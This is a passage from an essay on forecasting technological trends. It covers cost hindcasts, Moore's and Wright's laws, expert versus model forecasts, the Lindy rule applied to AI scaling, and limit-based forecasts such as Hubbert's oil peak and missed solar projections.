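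Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the model's predicted errors match the observed ones, so the agreement in overall size isn't independent confirmation. The match at every lead time with a single value is more impressive. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and the model then predicted errors that were too small. Some of the excess error may therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as a drift that changes over the years.

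Several of the series contain clear breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model them, but the hindcasts include their effects, because forecasts made just before a break are wrong about the years after it. They conclude that breaks occur but are not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless. This is direct evidence for local extrapolation, because it means a forecaster can ignore possible slowdowns and still make useful forecasts, though with a wider error band.

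The forecasts had no detectable bias at lead times of up to 11 years. Beyond that, actual progress tended to be a little slower than predicted. Slowing trends would produce this pattern. A damped trend, whose growth rate shrinks by a fixed factor each period, could allow for it. But there is little evidence at long lead times. Judging by the lengths of the series, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for even one 20-year forecast.

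In the hindcasts, uncertainty was greater for technologies that improved faster. Across the 53 series, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift, or yearly rate of improvement. A technology with a drift of 0.10 would then have a K of about 0.10, and one with a drift of 0.50 a K of about 0.40. For a five-year forecast based on ten past changes, the error is a factor of 1.3 for the slower technology and 3.0 for the faster one. The faster technology is also expected to improve much more in those five years, so the two errors are similar in proportion to expected progress.

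Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen for decades and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. They used 33 past changes, a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and the correction for correlated shocks. They estimated a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 5% chance that modules would cost more than in 2013.

A hold-out test, which hides the last part of a series and forecasts it, is often much easier than these hindcasts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes one in which researchers fitted an exponential to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell inside the predicted range. Forecasting four years from 44 years of data is a weak test of a method that people use to look ten or 20 years ahead.

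### Extending the trend over time or over production

The hindcasts so far assume that costs fall as time passes. Forecasters call this *Moore's law*, after the computer-chip trend, even when they apply it to other technologies. The main alternative is *Wright's law*, or the experience curve, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles.

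Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. For every starting year, they fitted each rule by regression to all the earlier data and forecast the later years. Wright's law forecast best, followed closely by Moore's law. A rule that used only annual production, to represent economies of scale, did worse at short lead times. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so knowing which technology is hard to predict matters more than choosing among the better rules.

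Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production itself usually grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows as e^(rt) and cost falls as e^(−at). Then

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−a/r)

which is Wright's law. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 7.2% every year. Past data from such a technology can't show whether time or production is responsible.

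Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk approach. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. They showed mathematically that the two laws give similar forecasts because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs of yearly production and so grows almost steadily over time. If production grows by 10% a year with yearly shocks of 10%, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points. For solar modules, the two methods gave forecast drifts of −0.1213 and −0.1209 a year.

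The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes, which is the important case for predicting a slowdown. If annual production stops growing, Moore's law still predicts the same yearly fall in cost. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last. In the example with a doubling every three years, the next three doublings after production levels off would take about 4, 9 and 17 years. Costs would still fall by 20% per doubling, but the yearly rate of decline would shrink.

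Nagy and colleagues could not test this because their database had too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth. They suspected that Moore's law would do much worse over long periods. Lafond and colleagues cite contrary evidence that costs fell exponentially in some fields even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. The correlation between production and cost also doesn't establish that making more units lowers the cost, since lower prices lead people to buy more.

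Someone who relies on Wright's law must also forecast production, which can bring back the problem of the ceiling. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of electric trucks, reports that battery packs have become 28% cheaper with each doubling of production, while production has grown by 60% a year. It combines these trends to forecast a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, down from about $100 in 2024. But if both trends continued unchanged for those 26 years, production would double nearly 18 times and the price would fall to about 30 cents. Reaching $27 takes only four doublings, so the forecast is plausible only if production growth slows sharply or something stops the cost from falling.

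### Expert forecasts against statistical models

The available comparisons of expert forecasts with extrapolations, nearly all from energy, do not show that experts have reliably predicted bends in a cost trend that an extrapolation would miss. Experts might be able to predict them because they can take account of things that a cost series does not contain, such as a new factory or a change in policy.

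Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of expert and model forecasts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took cost ranges that experts had given in structured surveys, produced forecasts from the same period with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Suitable data existed for six energy technologies, with lead times of at most ten years. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. CMCC, one of the institutes involved, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

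Both methods predicted costs that were too high for five of the six. The models assume that the past rate of change will continue, so costs below the forecast mean progress sped up. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five misses have a common cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The researchers caution against concluding that models beat experts in general.

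In this comparison, a forecaster who had assumed that costs would level off towards a floor would have done worse over the decade than one who simply extended the trends. However, Farmer and Lafond found that extrapolated forecasts were slightly too optimistic at long lead times, which favours predicting some slowdown. Neither result is strong enough to justify a general correction.

Other studies find similar weaknesses in expert forecasts. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their ranges. The truck study cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts that put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts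 surveyed in 2020 expected costs about 50% lower than those surveyed five years earlier had predicted.

Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Costs had been rising, and extrapolation would have predicted a further rise. Vested interests may explain part of that error, but the example also shows why a forecaster should look at the drift before accepting an expert's reason for expecting the trend to change.

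Experts may be more useful if they assess a technology's characteristics rather than forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and co-workers in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then use cost records from technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs will fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. The method is meant for new technologies, which have too short a history to extrapolate.

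### Choices that change the forecast

A forecaster who extrapolates has to choose how far back to look. Under the error formula, a longer window gives smaller errors. For a 20-year forecast with K = 0.15, the typical error is a factor of 4.5 with a window of five past changes and 2.4 with a window of 30. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 changes, by roughly as much as a constant drift would imply. Fewer than a third of their technologies had enough data to test longer windows.

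A long window is a bad choice if the growth rate has changed. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, based its central forecast on growth in launched payload since 2010, because a statistical test pointed to faster learning from about then. At 13.3% growth a year, the forecast cost falls from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040. The study also included a conservative forecast using growth over 30 years and an optimistic one using growth over ten. Publishing all three shows readers how much the forecast depends on the window. But choosing a window after noticing fast recent growth is risky, because a few lucky years can look like a new trend.

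Errors at the end points of the window also affect the forecast. Suppose a measurement error makes the last cost in the example of the $36.80 product 10% too high. This raises the starting point of the forecast by 10% and makes the past decline look slower. Twenty years ahead, the two effects multiply to 1.1³, so the forecast is 33% too high. Averaging the last few values or comparing the result with a regression line helps reveal such an error.

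It also matters whether the series contains all products or only those that set a record, because records rise when more people try. If the natural logarithm of product quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 100 products will be about a third better than the best of ten, even though the typical product is the same. A field that is attracting many new entrants can therefore show fast growth in its best products that will fade once the number of entrants stops rising.

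Record series can also hide a slowdown. Suppose the record doubled every year for five years and has not been broken in the two years since. A line from the first record to the last shows one doubling a year, but growth up to today has been five doublings in seven years. The forecaster should count the time since the last record, and should not estimate K from records alone, because a record can never fall.

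Finally, the forecaster must choose what to measure. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of solar modules has fallen faster than the other costs of a solar plant. Suppose modules initially make up half of a plant's cost and become cheaper with a drift of −0.10, while the other costs stay constant. The total cost falls by about 5% in the first year, but by less than 2% a year on average in the second decade. A forecaster who extrapolates the total will miss this slowdown, but could predict it without an S-curve by forecasting the two parts separately.

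Forecasts can differ even when they use the same measure and learning rate. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, compared models that differ in whether experience carries over between regions and between versions of the technology. Their cost forecasts differed materially at the same learning rate. An error band calculated from one model does not include this uncertainty.

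The formula has been tested on costs, and its results there are little evidence of how well it works for other quantities. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They presented this as a simple extrapolation and hoped to develop a way of judging its reliability later. Solar's share, like a benchmark score, has a maximum, so its growth must eventually slow.

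### Technologies missing from the record

All these hindcasts use technologies that somebody found worth documenting for years. A technology that stalled early and disappeared probably left no data series to test, and leaving out such failures makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is.

The technologies in these data sets are a selected sample. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find but required at least ten years of it. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the database comes from published experience curves, which people tend to plot for products that have one. Farmer and Lafond added to the problem by removing 13 series that failed a test for improvement. They applied the test to each technology's complete history, including the years their hindcasts would forecast. A technology that improved for a while and then reversed was more likely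 to fail, and a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude it.

The sample is also less varied than one might expect from 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of them as chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the cost of many raw materials. Long series also produce far more forecasts than short ones. By my count from the series lengths, milk in the United States accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts.

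Farmer and Lafond made two checks that answer part of the objection. They gave every technology equal weight, and they removed a random half of the technologies, repeating this 10,000 times. Neither check changed the results in any important way, so the findings don't depend on milk or any other single product. But a random half of a biased sample has the same bias, so these checks can't show whether the findings hold for technologies that never entered the database.

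The hindcasts are most informative about technologies that have already improved steadily and that people will probably keep making and measuring. For these technologies, they show that a forecaster could extend the trend for about a decade without systematic error and give a roughly accurate error band. A young technology with three good years behind it may be of a kind that the database leaves out, so the forecaster should allow for a greater chance that its trend will break.

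None of the three hindcast studies tested an S-curve, so they do not show that extrapolation beats a forecast with a ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes one comparison that included both. Logistic curves and an exponential were each less accurate than a Lotka–Volterra model, in which the growth of one technology depends on the growth of others.

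## How long a trend of unknown cause can be expected to last

Knowing that exponential growth must end doesn't help a forecaster distinguish a trend that is about to slow from one that will continue for decades. A causal model might, but a forecaster who has neither a causal model nor a record of similar technologies may know little more than how long the trend has lasted so far. Several writers have tried to use that age to estimate the probability that a trend will continue for a given time.

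### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the best-known attempt to estimate how long something will last from its age alone in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumes that an observer is unlikely to be looking at a special time. If you come across something at a moment that is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifespan, there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, and so a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again as it has already lasted.

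The same reasoning works for any further period. If a is the age and s a number of additional years, the thing lasts at least s more years only if a is at most a fraction a/(a + s) of its whole lifespan. A random moment falls that early with probability

a / (a + s)

Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect* that Gott first used the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. There was a 50% probability that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age, which gives a range of 2.7 to 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit. In print, Gott mostly uses the middle 95%, which puts the remaining life between 1/39 and 39 times the age. For the human species, he gives a total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years.

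Gott also tested the method, and reports in *Space Longevity* that the 95% range was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, with one case undecided. Of 44 Broadway plays running that day, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their ranges. But the upper end of each range is about 1,500 times the lower end, and Ord shows that such ranges are about right for a cross-section of almost anything. They would contain the remaining lifespans of 96% of people because the formula's errors for the young and the old balance out, even though a 90-year-old has no chance of reaching 180. The tests therefore don't show that age predicts how long a particular leader, play or trend will last.

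### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule leads to the same formula from an assumption about lifespans instead of observers. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote, set in Lindy's Deli, about predicting the careers of comedians. It holds exactly when durations follow a Pareto law, in which the share of things still going at age t falls in proportion to 1/t^α. A trend of age a then ends within s more years with probability

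1 − (a / (a + s))^α

With α = 1, this agrees with Gott's formula. A higher α means that trends tend to end sooner.

People who say that a trend should last "about as long again" may mean its median or its mean remaining life, and Ord points out that no Pareto distribution makes both equal the trend's age. With α = 1, the median remaining life equals the age, but the mean is infinite because a few cases last extremely long. With α = 2, the mean remaining life equals the age, but the median is only 41% of it. For a seven-year-old trend, the median remaining life is 7 years with α = 1 and 2.9 years with α = 2.

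If a trend has a fixed, known chance of ending each year, its age does not help predict how much longer it will last. If that chance is 10%, the trend is more likely than not to last six more years (53%) but not seven (48%), whether it is in its first year or its fiftieth. The table compares the three assumptions for a trend that is seven years old.

| Years from now | Still intact, α = 1 | Still intact, α = 2 | Still intact, 10% chance of ending a year |
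|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 77% | 90% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% | 81% |
| 5 | 58% | 34% | 59% |
| 7 | 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 10 | 41% | 17% | 35% |
| 20 | 26% | 7% | 12% |

For the first seven years, the Lindy rule with α = 1 and the fixed 10% chance give almost the same results. In those years, the value of α makes far more difference than the choice between the two.

Ord shows that a forecaster's estimate of a trend's remaining life can grow with the trend's age even if the trend becomes no less likely to end. If the yearly chance of ending is constant but unknown, each year of survival is evidence that the chance is low. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this with draws from an urn. If every mixture of black and white balls is equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing a black ball after n white balls in a row is 1/(n + 2). If each year is a draw and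 a black ball ends the trend, a seven-year-old trend has an 11% chance of ending next year and a 20% chance of ending within two years, close to the 22% in the table.

The effect can also hold when a trend becomes more likely to end as it ages. If the yearly chance of ending rises in proportion to age, and only the scale of that rise is unknown, the result approaches a Pareto law with α = 2. But the effect disappears if the chance rises exponentially. It also fades over time if the forecaster is sure that the yearly chance is above some minimum, because the estimate then can't fall below that minimum, however long the trend lasts.

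### How far to extend the line

On any of these assumptions, extrapolation is the better bet over short lead times but loses its advantage over long ones. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for seven years and will stop growing altogether when the trend ends. With α = 1, the median forecast for five years ahead is on the trend line, at 32 times today's level. Twenty years ahead, the trend line is at about a million times today's level, but the median forecast is only 128 times that level, because growth has an even chance of stopping within seven years. With α = 2, the median forecast never exceeds about 7.5 times today's level. Real trends often slow without stopping, which would narrow the gap between the trend line and the median forecast.

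A forecaster who uses these estimates to name the year the trend will end will very likely be wrong. With α = 1, the most likely year is the next one, and even that has a probability of only 12.5%. The probability for the seventh year is about 4%. A prediction that the trend will end within 20 years will probably be right.

These odds bear on the complaint that a model in which growth never ends misleads its users. A man who predicts each evening that he will be alive the next day, because he always has been, will be wrong only once, yet he would be foolish not to write a will. Defenders of local extrapolation reply that anyone worried about misuse can end the chart at the last year the forecast covers.

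The Lindy formula offers one way to choose the year in which the extrapolated line should stop. A forecaster who wants three-to-one odds that the trend still holds at that point, and who assumes α = 1, should extend the line by a third of the trend's age, or 2.3 years for a seven-year-old trend. With α = 2, the extension shrinks to about one year. Printing the odds beside the line lets the forecaster warn users that growth will end without having to invent a ceiling.

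### Alexander's default for AI

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander proposes the Lindy rule as the default for AI. He would rather understand the process that drives a trend, and would use the rule only when that process is truly unknown. He illustrates the rule with a geyser and a sign giving the time of its last eruption. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers would not expect an eruption in the next hour if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but one would seem quite likely if the last was ten minutes ago.

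Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22%. The formula gives this figure when α = 1 (1 − 7/9 = 0.22). He also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", which is true of the median but not of the mean. A mean of seven more years requires α = 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

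He uses the rule to argue that anyone who claims AI capabilities will never reach some alarming level must defend that claim in one of two ways. If they have a model of AI progress, they should say what it is, show that they have worked out the obvious inputs, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't expect what the Lindy rule predicts.

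Both demands are reasonable, and "all exponentials become sigmoids" meets neither. However, people who are confident that the trend will continue may also have to explain why. If the alarming level is two years away at the current pace, the rule with α = 1 gives a 78% chance that the trend will last long enough to reach it. If the level is ten years away, the chance falls to 41%, and anyone confident that the trend will reach it needs to give a reason. Alexander's examples of premature predictions, such as those about solar power and birth rates, do not show how often such predictions fail, because he chose them for having failed.

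Alexander's rule estimates how long a trend will continue before it changes shape, whether by slowing down or speeding up. The 22% is the chance of either change within two years, so if acceleration is possible, the chance of a slowdown in that time is lower than 22%.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Alexander mentions the release of GPT-1 as an alternative, which he dates to 2017, though OpenAI released it in 2018. Other dates are just as defensible.

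| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Ends within two years, α = 1 | Ends within two years, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, success of the AlexNet image-recognition network | 14 years | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, his date for the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, arrival of reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% | 79% |

Because the rule measures a trend's age from its last change of shape, a forecaster has to decide whether reasoning models started a new trend or continued the old one. That decision requires a view on what drives AI progress, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

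### What the age of a trend can tell you

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects Gott's derivation. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that something picked at random while in progress has an even chance of being in the first half of its life. But this is true only while you don't know its age. Once you do, the chance that it lasts s more years is

(share of such things that last at least a + s years) / (share that last at least a years)

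How much longer a trend of a given age can be expected to last depends entirely on how long trends of that kind last. If every trend of some kind lasted exactly ten years, half of those in progress at any moment would be in their first five years, yet a seven-year-old one would certainly have three years left. Caves shows that Gott's formula gives a valid prediction only if the forecaster has already assumed the Pareto law with α = 1, and the argument about a random moment adds nothing to that assumption.

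In 1999, Caves tried to make the point by offering Gott a set of bets. He listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave every dog an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. Caves would have won all six bets, but Gott declined them, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list.

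The dog example shows how the formula can mislead a forecaster who ignores a known timescale. Caves still considers the formula the best available when no timescale can be identified, but he thinks this is rare for human institutions and creations. He adds that watching how something develops is usually more useful than any assumption made in advance. For a growth trend, that could mean checking whether suppliers can still expand as fast as the trend requires.

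Growth that uses up a finite resource becomes more likely to end the longer it continues. In a trend that doubles every year, each year's growth consumes about as much as all the earlier years together. Suppose the forecaster knows that the limit is at most a thousand times today's level, and that each of the ten doublings needed to reach that level is equally likely to be the one that hits the limit. The chance of hitting it is 1 in 10 in the first year. If growth survives, the chance rises to 1 in 9, then 1 in 8, and reaches certainty in the tenth year. The Lindy rule with α = 1 would give the same trend, at seven years old, a 41% chance of lasting more than ten further years. The rule is wrong here because it makes continued growth more likely with each year the trend survives.

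People may also notice a trend late in its life, when it is already conspicuous. If discussion of a trend doubles every year until growth stops, about half of it takes place in the final year. Someone who takes an interest because everyone is talking about the trend is therefore likely to arrive late, rather than at a random moment. If forecasters noticed a trend only in the second half of its life, and were equally likely to notice it at any point in that half, a seven-year-old trend would have a 44% chance of ending within two years, twice Alexander's figure, and could last at most another seven years. The bias is weaker for someone who has followed the field since before it was popular.

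### How often technology trends have changed course

A count of past trends and how long they lasted would be better than choosing α by assumption. The nearest thing to one is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and measured how many years ahead of it the new value was. They found a jump of at least ten years of progress in 20 of the 38 trends, and a clear jump of more than a century in 12. On average, clear jumps of that size occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history.

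All of these are jumps upwards, so the count doesn't give the rate of slowdowns. Grace, one of the researchers, comes closer to that rate in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). She notes that "at a glance" 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at least once, and that in 14 of the 15 such a change coincided with a jump. She presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a large jump has reason to be wary of assuming the old growth rate will resume.

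Many of the documented changes are accelerations. The record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The yearly gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

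The same histories also contain long stalls, although the researchers did not count them. The record height of Egyptian pyramids rose to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years. The size of British warships grew ever faster until the 1860s, and extrapolating the curve gave infinitely large ships by the end of that decade. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger steamship, appeared shortly before then, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

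The figure of 15 out of 38 can't be converted into a yearly chance, because the trends cover very different lengths of time, from a few years for image-recognition contests to thousands of years for building heights. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The sample doesn't provide even a loose upper limit for slowdowns.

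Trends that have kept a consistent shape may be safer to extrapolate. Grace reports that ten trends looked exponential at some dates and linear at others, and all ten contained jumps. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. However, a jump can itself change the apparent shape of a trend, so some of the difference may come from how the trends were classified.

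Farmer and Lafond's cost hindcasts include the effects of trend breaks but don't count the breaks, so they don't give a value for α either. Until someone measures how long growth trends of a given kind last, a forecaster who uses the Lindy rule should publish results for several values of α and more than one starting date.

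## Forecasting a slowdown from known limits

The Lindy rule suits a forecaster who knows only a trend's age. Forecasters who also know what will slow the growth can do better, because they can measure that limit directly instead of waiting for it to show in the curve. Early in an epidemic, for example, a health ministry already knows the country's population and roughly how many people are immune.

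### From a limit to a date

The limits method has four steps.

1. Name the factor that will slow growth, such as the oil in the ground or the number of possible customers.
2. Estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the growth curve, such as a geological survey.
3. Work out when the trend would reach that ceiling at its current growth rate.
4. Ask what could raise the ceiling, and how soon.

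The third step needs one formula. If y is today's level, L the ceiling and k the relative growth rate, the number of years left is

ln(L/y) / k

This assumes that nothing slows growth before it reaches the ceiling. If growth follows a logistic curve and is still far below the ceiling, the formula gives the date of the inflection point instead. The percentage growth rate will have fallen by a tenth about three doubling times before that date.

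| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |

If a quantity doubles every year, a forecaster who puts its ceiling ten times too low will predict the slowdown only 3.3 years too early. The same mistake makes the prediction 33 years too early if the quantity doubles once a decade, so forecasters need a much better estimate of the ceiling when growth is slow.

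Slow growth also gives people more time to raise the ceiling. If the ceiling itself grows at a rate g, the trend closes the gap at the rate k − g, and the time to reach the ceiling becomes ln(L/y) / (k − g). Suppose the ceiling is ten times today's level and rises by 5% a year. A quantity that doubles every year reaches it after 3.6 years, compared with 3.3 if the ceiling were fixed, while one that doubles every ten years takes 112 years instead of 33.

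Most trends face several limits, and the lowest one determines when growth must slow. The world's solar capacity grew by about 26% a year between 2015 and 2025. If that rate continued, after about 40 more years the panels would have to catch all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A twofold error in the panels' assumed efficiency would move that date by only three years. However, the date is of little use to power grid planners, because something else will slow the growth of solar power long before then.

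### Hubbert's forecast for American oil

The best-known success of the method is M. King Hubbert's forecast of U.S. crude oil production, which he presented to an oil-industry meeting in Texas in March 1956. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) noted that production had risen by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and had grown more slowly since. He pointed out that ten doublings from the 1903 level of 100 million barrels a year would bring production to 100 billion, which no finite resource could supply for long.

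He then used two facts about any resource of fixed size. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a curve of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced. If you know roughly how much oil can be extracted, you know roughly what that area must be, which limits the shapes the curve can take.

Hubbert took his total from geologists' studies of oil-bearing rock. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil had estimated 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because of better recovery methods and added 20 billion for offshore oil, which made 150 billion. A separate estimate by Wallace Pratt was close to this, at about 144 billion after Hubbert removed the liquids that come from natural gas.

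The country had already produced 52.5 billion barrels. Each rectangle of the grid on Hubbert's chart stood for 25 billion, so the area under the whole curve could be six rectangles, and past production had filled about two. Production was still rising, so the peak had to lie ahead, but a late peak would leave too little oil for the long decline of ageing fields. Hubbert found that he could hardly draw the curve without a peak around 1965. When he raised his estimate of the total by 50 billion barrels, eight times the amount in the giant East Texas field, the peak moved only to about 1970.

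A simpler calculation gives similar dates. If production grows by 2% a year from the 1955 level of 2.42 billion barrels and peaks when half the oil is gone, the peak comes in 1964 for a total supply of 150 billion barrels and in 1972 for 200 billion.

Production peaked in November 1970 at 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Hubbert's higher curve predicted the correct year but put the peak at 3 billion barrels a year, about 15% below the actual 3.5 billion.

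Hubbert's success was partly luck. The accurate date came from his second curve, and AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* calls the extra 50 billion barrels behind it an arbitrary addition. His main estimate, made nine years ahead, was five years early, but that was still better than his opponents managed. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists later estimates, including the US Geological Survey's 1962 figure of 590 billion barrels, which the survey's Vincent McKelvey called conservative. With that total, the halfway calculation puts the peak in 2011. Tripling the ceiling moves the date by almost 40 years because oil production was growing slowly. Hubbert therefore needed a good estimate of the total, and he had one for the oil that drillers of his time could reach.

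### Shale and the world peak

American oil production fell for decades, then rose again when companies learned to drill sideways through dense shale and crack it with high-pressure water. This released oil that older wells could not reach. MarineLink reported that combined American output of oil, gas and condensates was on course to pass its 1972 peak, and crude oil production alone passed its 1970 record in 2018. The United States has produced well over 200 billion barrels, so even Hubbert's higher ceiling was too low.

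His figures were explicitly for oil "producible by methods now in use", and he knew that those methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground. He judged that better recovery was unlikely to affect the date of the peak if it came within the next 10 or 15 years, because such methods spread slowly. That was the fourth step of the method, and his answer held for the period he gave. He also counted a trillion barrels from American oil shale, but kept it out of the crude oil curve. (That was mostly a different rock, which has to be heated before it yields oil.)

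Hubbert's own paper gives an example of how a production forecast can fail over a longer lead time. Oil production in Illinois rose quickly after 1905, when prospectors searched by studying surface rocks, and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, and by 1940 production had reached a second peak, considerably higher than the first. A bell curve fitted to Illinois production in 1930 would have matched the earlier data very well but missed the second peak.

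For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak production rate about two and a half times that of 1956, which put the peak at about the year 2000. This total was much less certain than the American one. Weeks had estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East, but within a few years new discoveries led Hubbert to raise this to 375 billion, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude figure. After such a large revision, the estimate may well rise again.

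World oil production kept growing after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues note that the later forecasters who wrongly expected an imminent peak had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a peak, since the amount of oil is finite. But they lacked a reliable estimate of how much oil people would eventually extract. That amount increases when the price of oil rises or drilling improves, and a shortage encourages both. Some forecasters also stopped estimating the total independently. *Oil & Gas Journal* reports that Hubbert later inferred it from the production data by assuming a bell-shaped curve, a method with the same weakness as other curve fitting.

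### The airspeed record

A limit can also hold because nobody will pay to get past it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander says the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He argues that an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and an economist could have predicted that no country would spend enough to develop the next.

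The engineering half of this forecast is weaker than it looks. The record Alexander means is for piloted aircraft with air-breathing engines, and the American SR-71 spy plane has held it since 1976. But the X-15, a rocket plane, had already flown about twice as fast in 1967, so 3,500 km/h was never a physical limit on flight. The record has stood because faster aircraft were expensive and few people needed them, so the economist's half of the forecast is the important one. Alexander doesn't name anyone who made it in advance. The case shows that understanding causes can explain a slowdown, but it doesn't show how often forecasters get such judgements right beforehand.

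### Solar forecasts that levelled off too early

For more than a decade, forecasters of solar power predicted a slowdown that did not happen. Many of the best-known examples come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In its 2011 outlook, the IEA expected solar panels to generate 740 terawatt-hours in 2035, up from 20 in 2009, as pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) reports. The panels in place at the end of 2025 would generate about 2,400 terawatt-hours a year, roughly three times the 2035 forecast, even on the low assumption that they run at full power for only 1,000 hours a year.

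The 2018 outlook's main scenario still showed yearly solar additions falling, to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Additions in 2025 were more than five times that. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook* describes the pattern behind such misses, which the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra had charted for several years. Each new outlook raised its starting point to the latest actual figure and then held yearly additions roughly constant.

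Commercial forecasters made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected solar additions to top out at 120–125 GW a year through 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020. BloombergNEF, a research firm, forecast 124–157 GW for 2021 and later raised it to 160–209 GW.

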